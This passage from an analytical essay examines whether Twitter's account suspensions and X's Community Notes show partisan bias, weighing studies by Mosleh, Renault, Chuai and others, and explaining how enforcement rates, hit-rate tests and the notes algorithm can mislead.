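| 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 2.1 |

The rule does not use political affiliation, but it always suspends more Trump users than Biden users. The ratio also depends on how strict the rule is. If Twitter suspended everyone who shared more than ten low-quality links, it would suspend all of the Trump users and none of the Biden users. The similarity between the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions therefore does not show that conduct explains nearly all of the disparity.

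The same suspension rates could also come from biased enforcement. In the next table, Twitter suspends only people who broke its rules, and every row produces the actual rates of 4.5% and 19.6%:

| Per 1,000 users in each group | Biden users who broke rules | Share of them suspended | Trump users who broke rules | Share of them suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal enforcement | 90 | 50% | 392 | 50% |
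| Harsher on Trump users | 180 | 25% | 280 | 70% |
| Harsher on Biden users | 50 | 90% | 490 | 40% |

The difference in links makes it likely that Trump users broke misinformation rules more often, but that is true in all three rows. The suspension gap alone is therefore not evidence of bias against conservatives, and the study does not show that Twitter was unbiased. In a summary, Mosleh accepts that the analysis does not rule out bias, but goes too far in also saying that the gap "should not be attributed to partisan bias", because some of it could be.

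Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, quotes a caption from the paper stating that political orientation is "not a unique predictor" of suspension. Other characteristics also predict suspension, but this does not establish that Twitter treated Trump and Biden users equally when their conduct was the same.

### Links, rule-breaking and reasons for suspension

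Sharing a link to an unreliable site is not the same as breaking a rule. Such a site can publish a true story, and a user can link to a false one to criticize it. People can also break the rules without linking to anything, for example by threatening someone.

Chowdhury, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension*, compared about 355,000 suspended accounts that had discussed the 2020 election with a similar number of accounts still active:

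| | Suspended accounts | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.78% | 0.43% |
| Offensive tweets | 6.45% | 5.21% |
| Spam tweets | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| Tweets with conspiracy hashtags or links to propaganda sites | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Average age of account | 964 days | 1,973 days |
| Tweets per day | 33.5 | 20.8 |

Suspended accounts did worse on every kind of misconduct, but relative to how much accounts vary, they differed from other accounts most in age, not misinformation. Many suspensions may therefore have targeted spam or fake accounts. If those were more common among Trump users, a neutral policy would again produce a gap, but for a different reason from the one in the *Nature* paper. The software that classified the tweets also missed many violations, so these percentages are low estimates.

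Timing is another difficulty, because Mosleh and colleagues measured conduct before the election but counted suspensions over the following nine months. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose accounts mostly shared right-wing content. In March it began removing accounts that repeatedly posted medical misinformation, according to *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The links a user shared in October 2020 may predict suspension under these policies without being the reason for it.

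The rules themselves may also not have been neutral. A ban on QAnon accounts would have fallen mostly on the right even if Twitter had applied it identically to everyone. Whether the ban was fair depends on the harm it prevented, much as the fairness of Duke Power's diploma requirement depended on whether the job needed a diploma.

Balancing the panel by party removes only biases that differ by party. Republicans and Democrats might both distrust a small site because they have never heard of it. If Trump users shared such sites more often, the panel's ratings would exaggerate how much unreliable news they shared. The fact-checkers' ratings offer some protection against this, since professionals can look a site up. But neither group of raters chose the 60 sites, and a different selection could have changed the size of the gap.

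### Data that would separate neutral from biased enforcement

The most direct test would start with a random sample of posts from both groups, including posts that Twitter took no action on. Politically balanced raters would judge each post against the company's written rules without seeing who wrote it. Researchers could then check whether Twitter punished equally serious violations equally often. They would need the company's reason for each suspension. They would also need each user's earlier violations, because a fifth offense may deserve a harsher response than a first.

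Researchers could avoid some of this work with an audit study, in which they post identical borderline messages from accounts that differ only in their apparent politics. Records of successful appeals would be less informative. If conservatives won a larger share of their appeals, moderators might have suspended them on weaker grounds, but infra-marginality affects this comparison just as it affects hit rates in police searches.

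European law provides part of what researchers need. Anna Lenhart explains in Jackson's collection that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions, and that the European Commission collects those reasons in a public database. The database leaves out the posts and accounts, so researchers can't use it to compare similar conduct. Another part of the law lets them apply to platforms for more data. The United States has no similar law.

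### When users do the flagging

X's Community Notes feature lets volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers can use these notes to compare the parties without relying on fact-checkers or company staff to judge individual posts.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe how the algorithm predicts each rating:

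rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

A note with a leaning of 0.5 gains 0.5 with a rater whose leaning is 1 and loses 0.5 with a rater whose leaning is −1. If only raters on one side like a note, the algorithm attributes their approval to the shared leaning. If both sides like it, the algorithm gives it a high helpfulness score. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

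*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analyzed 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024. The researchers inferred each poster's party using methods based on the accounts the poster followed. When those methods disagreed or one was unavailable, they applied a language model to the poster's tweets.

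| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 87,200 | about 131,100 | 1.5 |
| Share of notes rated helpful | 6.78% | 10.41% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 5,911 | 13,658 | 2.3 |

The paper calls the last row a count of posts, but the figures add up to the number of helpful notes, and one post can have several. Using only one of the two methods based on whom authors follow lowers the ratio from 2.3 to either 1.7 or 2.1. Republicans' share of helpful notes was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%).

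Volunteers often write notes about their political opponents, so one explanation for the disparity is that Democrats write more notes. Renault and colleagues reply that extra partisan notes about Republicans should fail when raters from both sides judge them, but notes about Republicans were rated helpful more often. Their odds of being rated helpful were still 63% higher after the researchers adjusted for the post's topic and the author's verification status, followers and number of tweets. The share of notes rated helpful works like a hit rate, and by a simple outcome test, volunteers flag Democrats on weaker grounds. For example, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts were rated helpful.

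The researchers also checked whether Republicans post more, which could explain the disparity. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the difference had shrunk since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. This count is a useful external reference, but it treats a post with ten readers the same as one with ten million. A post that few people see is unlikely to attract a note, so views would be a better basis for comparison.

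Community Notes also covers posts without links, and its contributors assess particular claims instead of whole websites. This makes it better evidence than the 2020 data for the claim that Republicans posted more misleading content. It can't show whether Twitter suspended people fairly in 2020, when the company had different owners and rules.

### What cross-party agreement can miss

Requiring agreement between political opponents also leaves some falsehoods unlabeled. Rand acknowledges in MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* that partisan disagreement can prevent helpful notes from appearing. Suppose each party attracts 10,000 accurate notes on misleading posts, but raters agree on 23% of the notes about Republicans and 10% of those about Democrats. Published notes about Republicans would then outnumber those about Democrats by 2.3 to 1, even though the parties misled people equally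 often. There is no direct evidence of such a large difference in agreement, but checking a sample of unpublished notes could rule it out.

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. In datasets designed to resemble X's, it left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every scenario, even with honest raters. When 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. These failures would bias the comparison between parties only if they affected notes about one party more than notes about the other. Truong and colleagues did not estimate whether this happens on X, but they found that a small group of raters could suppress notes with a particular leaning.

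*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Mosleh co-wrote, examined 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Posts from the most Republican accounts had about 12% higher odds of receiving a note than posts from the most Democratic accounts. This gap is much smaller than the one in the earlier study, but the outcome is any note, helpful or not, and the analysis adjusts for how misleading a language model rated each post. It also adjusts for whether the post's author followed politicians whom fact-checkers had rated as untruthful. That adjustment may remove part of a real difference between the parties, and it brings back the fact-checkers' judgments that Community Notes was supposed to avoid. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap could reflect either partisan choices about what to check or a real difference in misleading posts.

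The direction of a disparity can also depend on who does the flagging. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that note writers focus more on Republicans, while people who request notes disproportionately target Democrats. The imbalance in requests looks small in the data from Chuai and colleagues, where requested posts had an average partisan score of −0.035 on a scale from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). Since Democrats post more on X, this lean could arise even if users requested notes on both parties' posts at the same rate.
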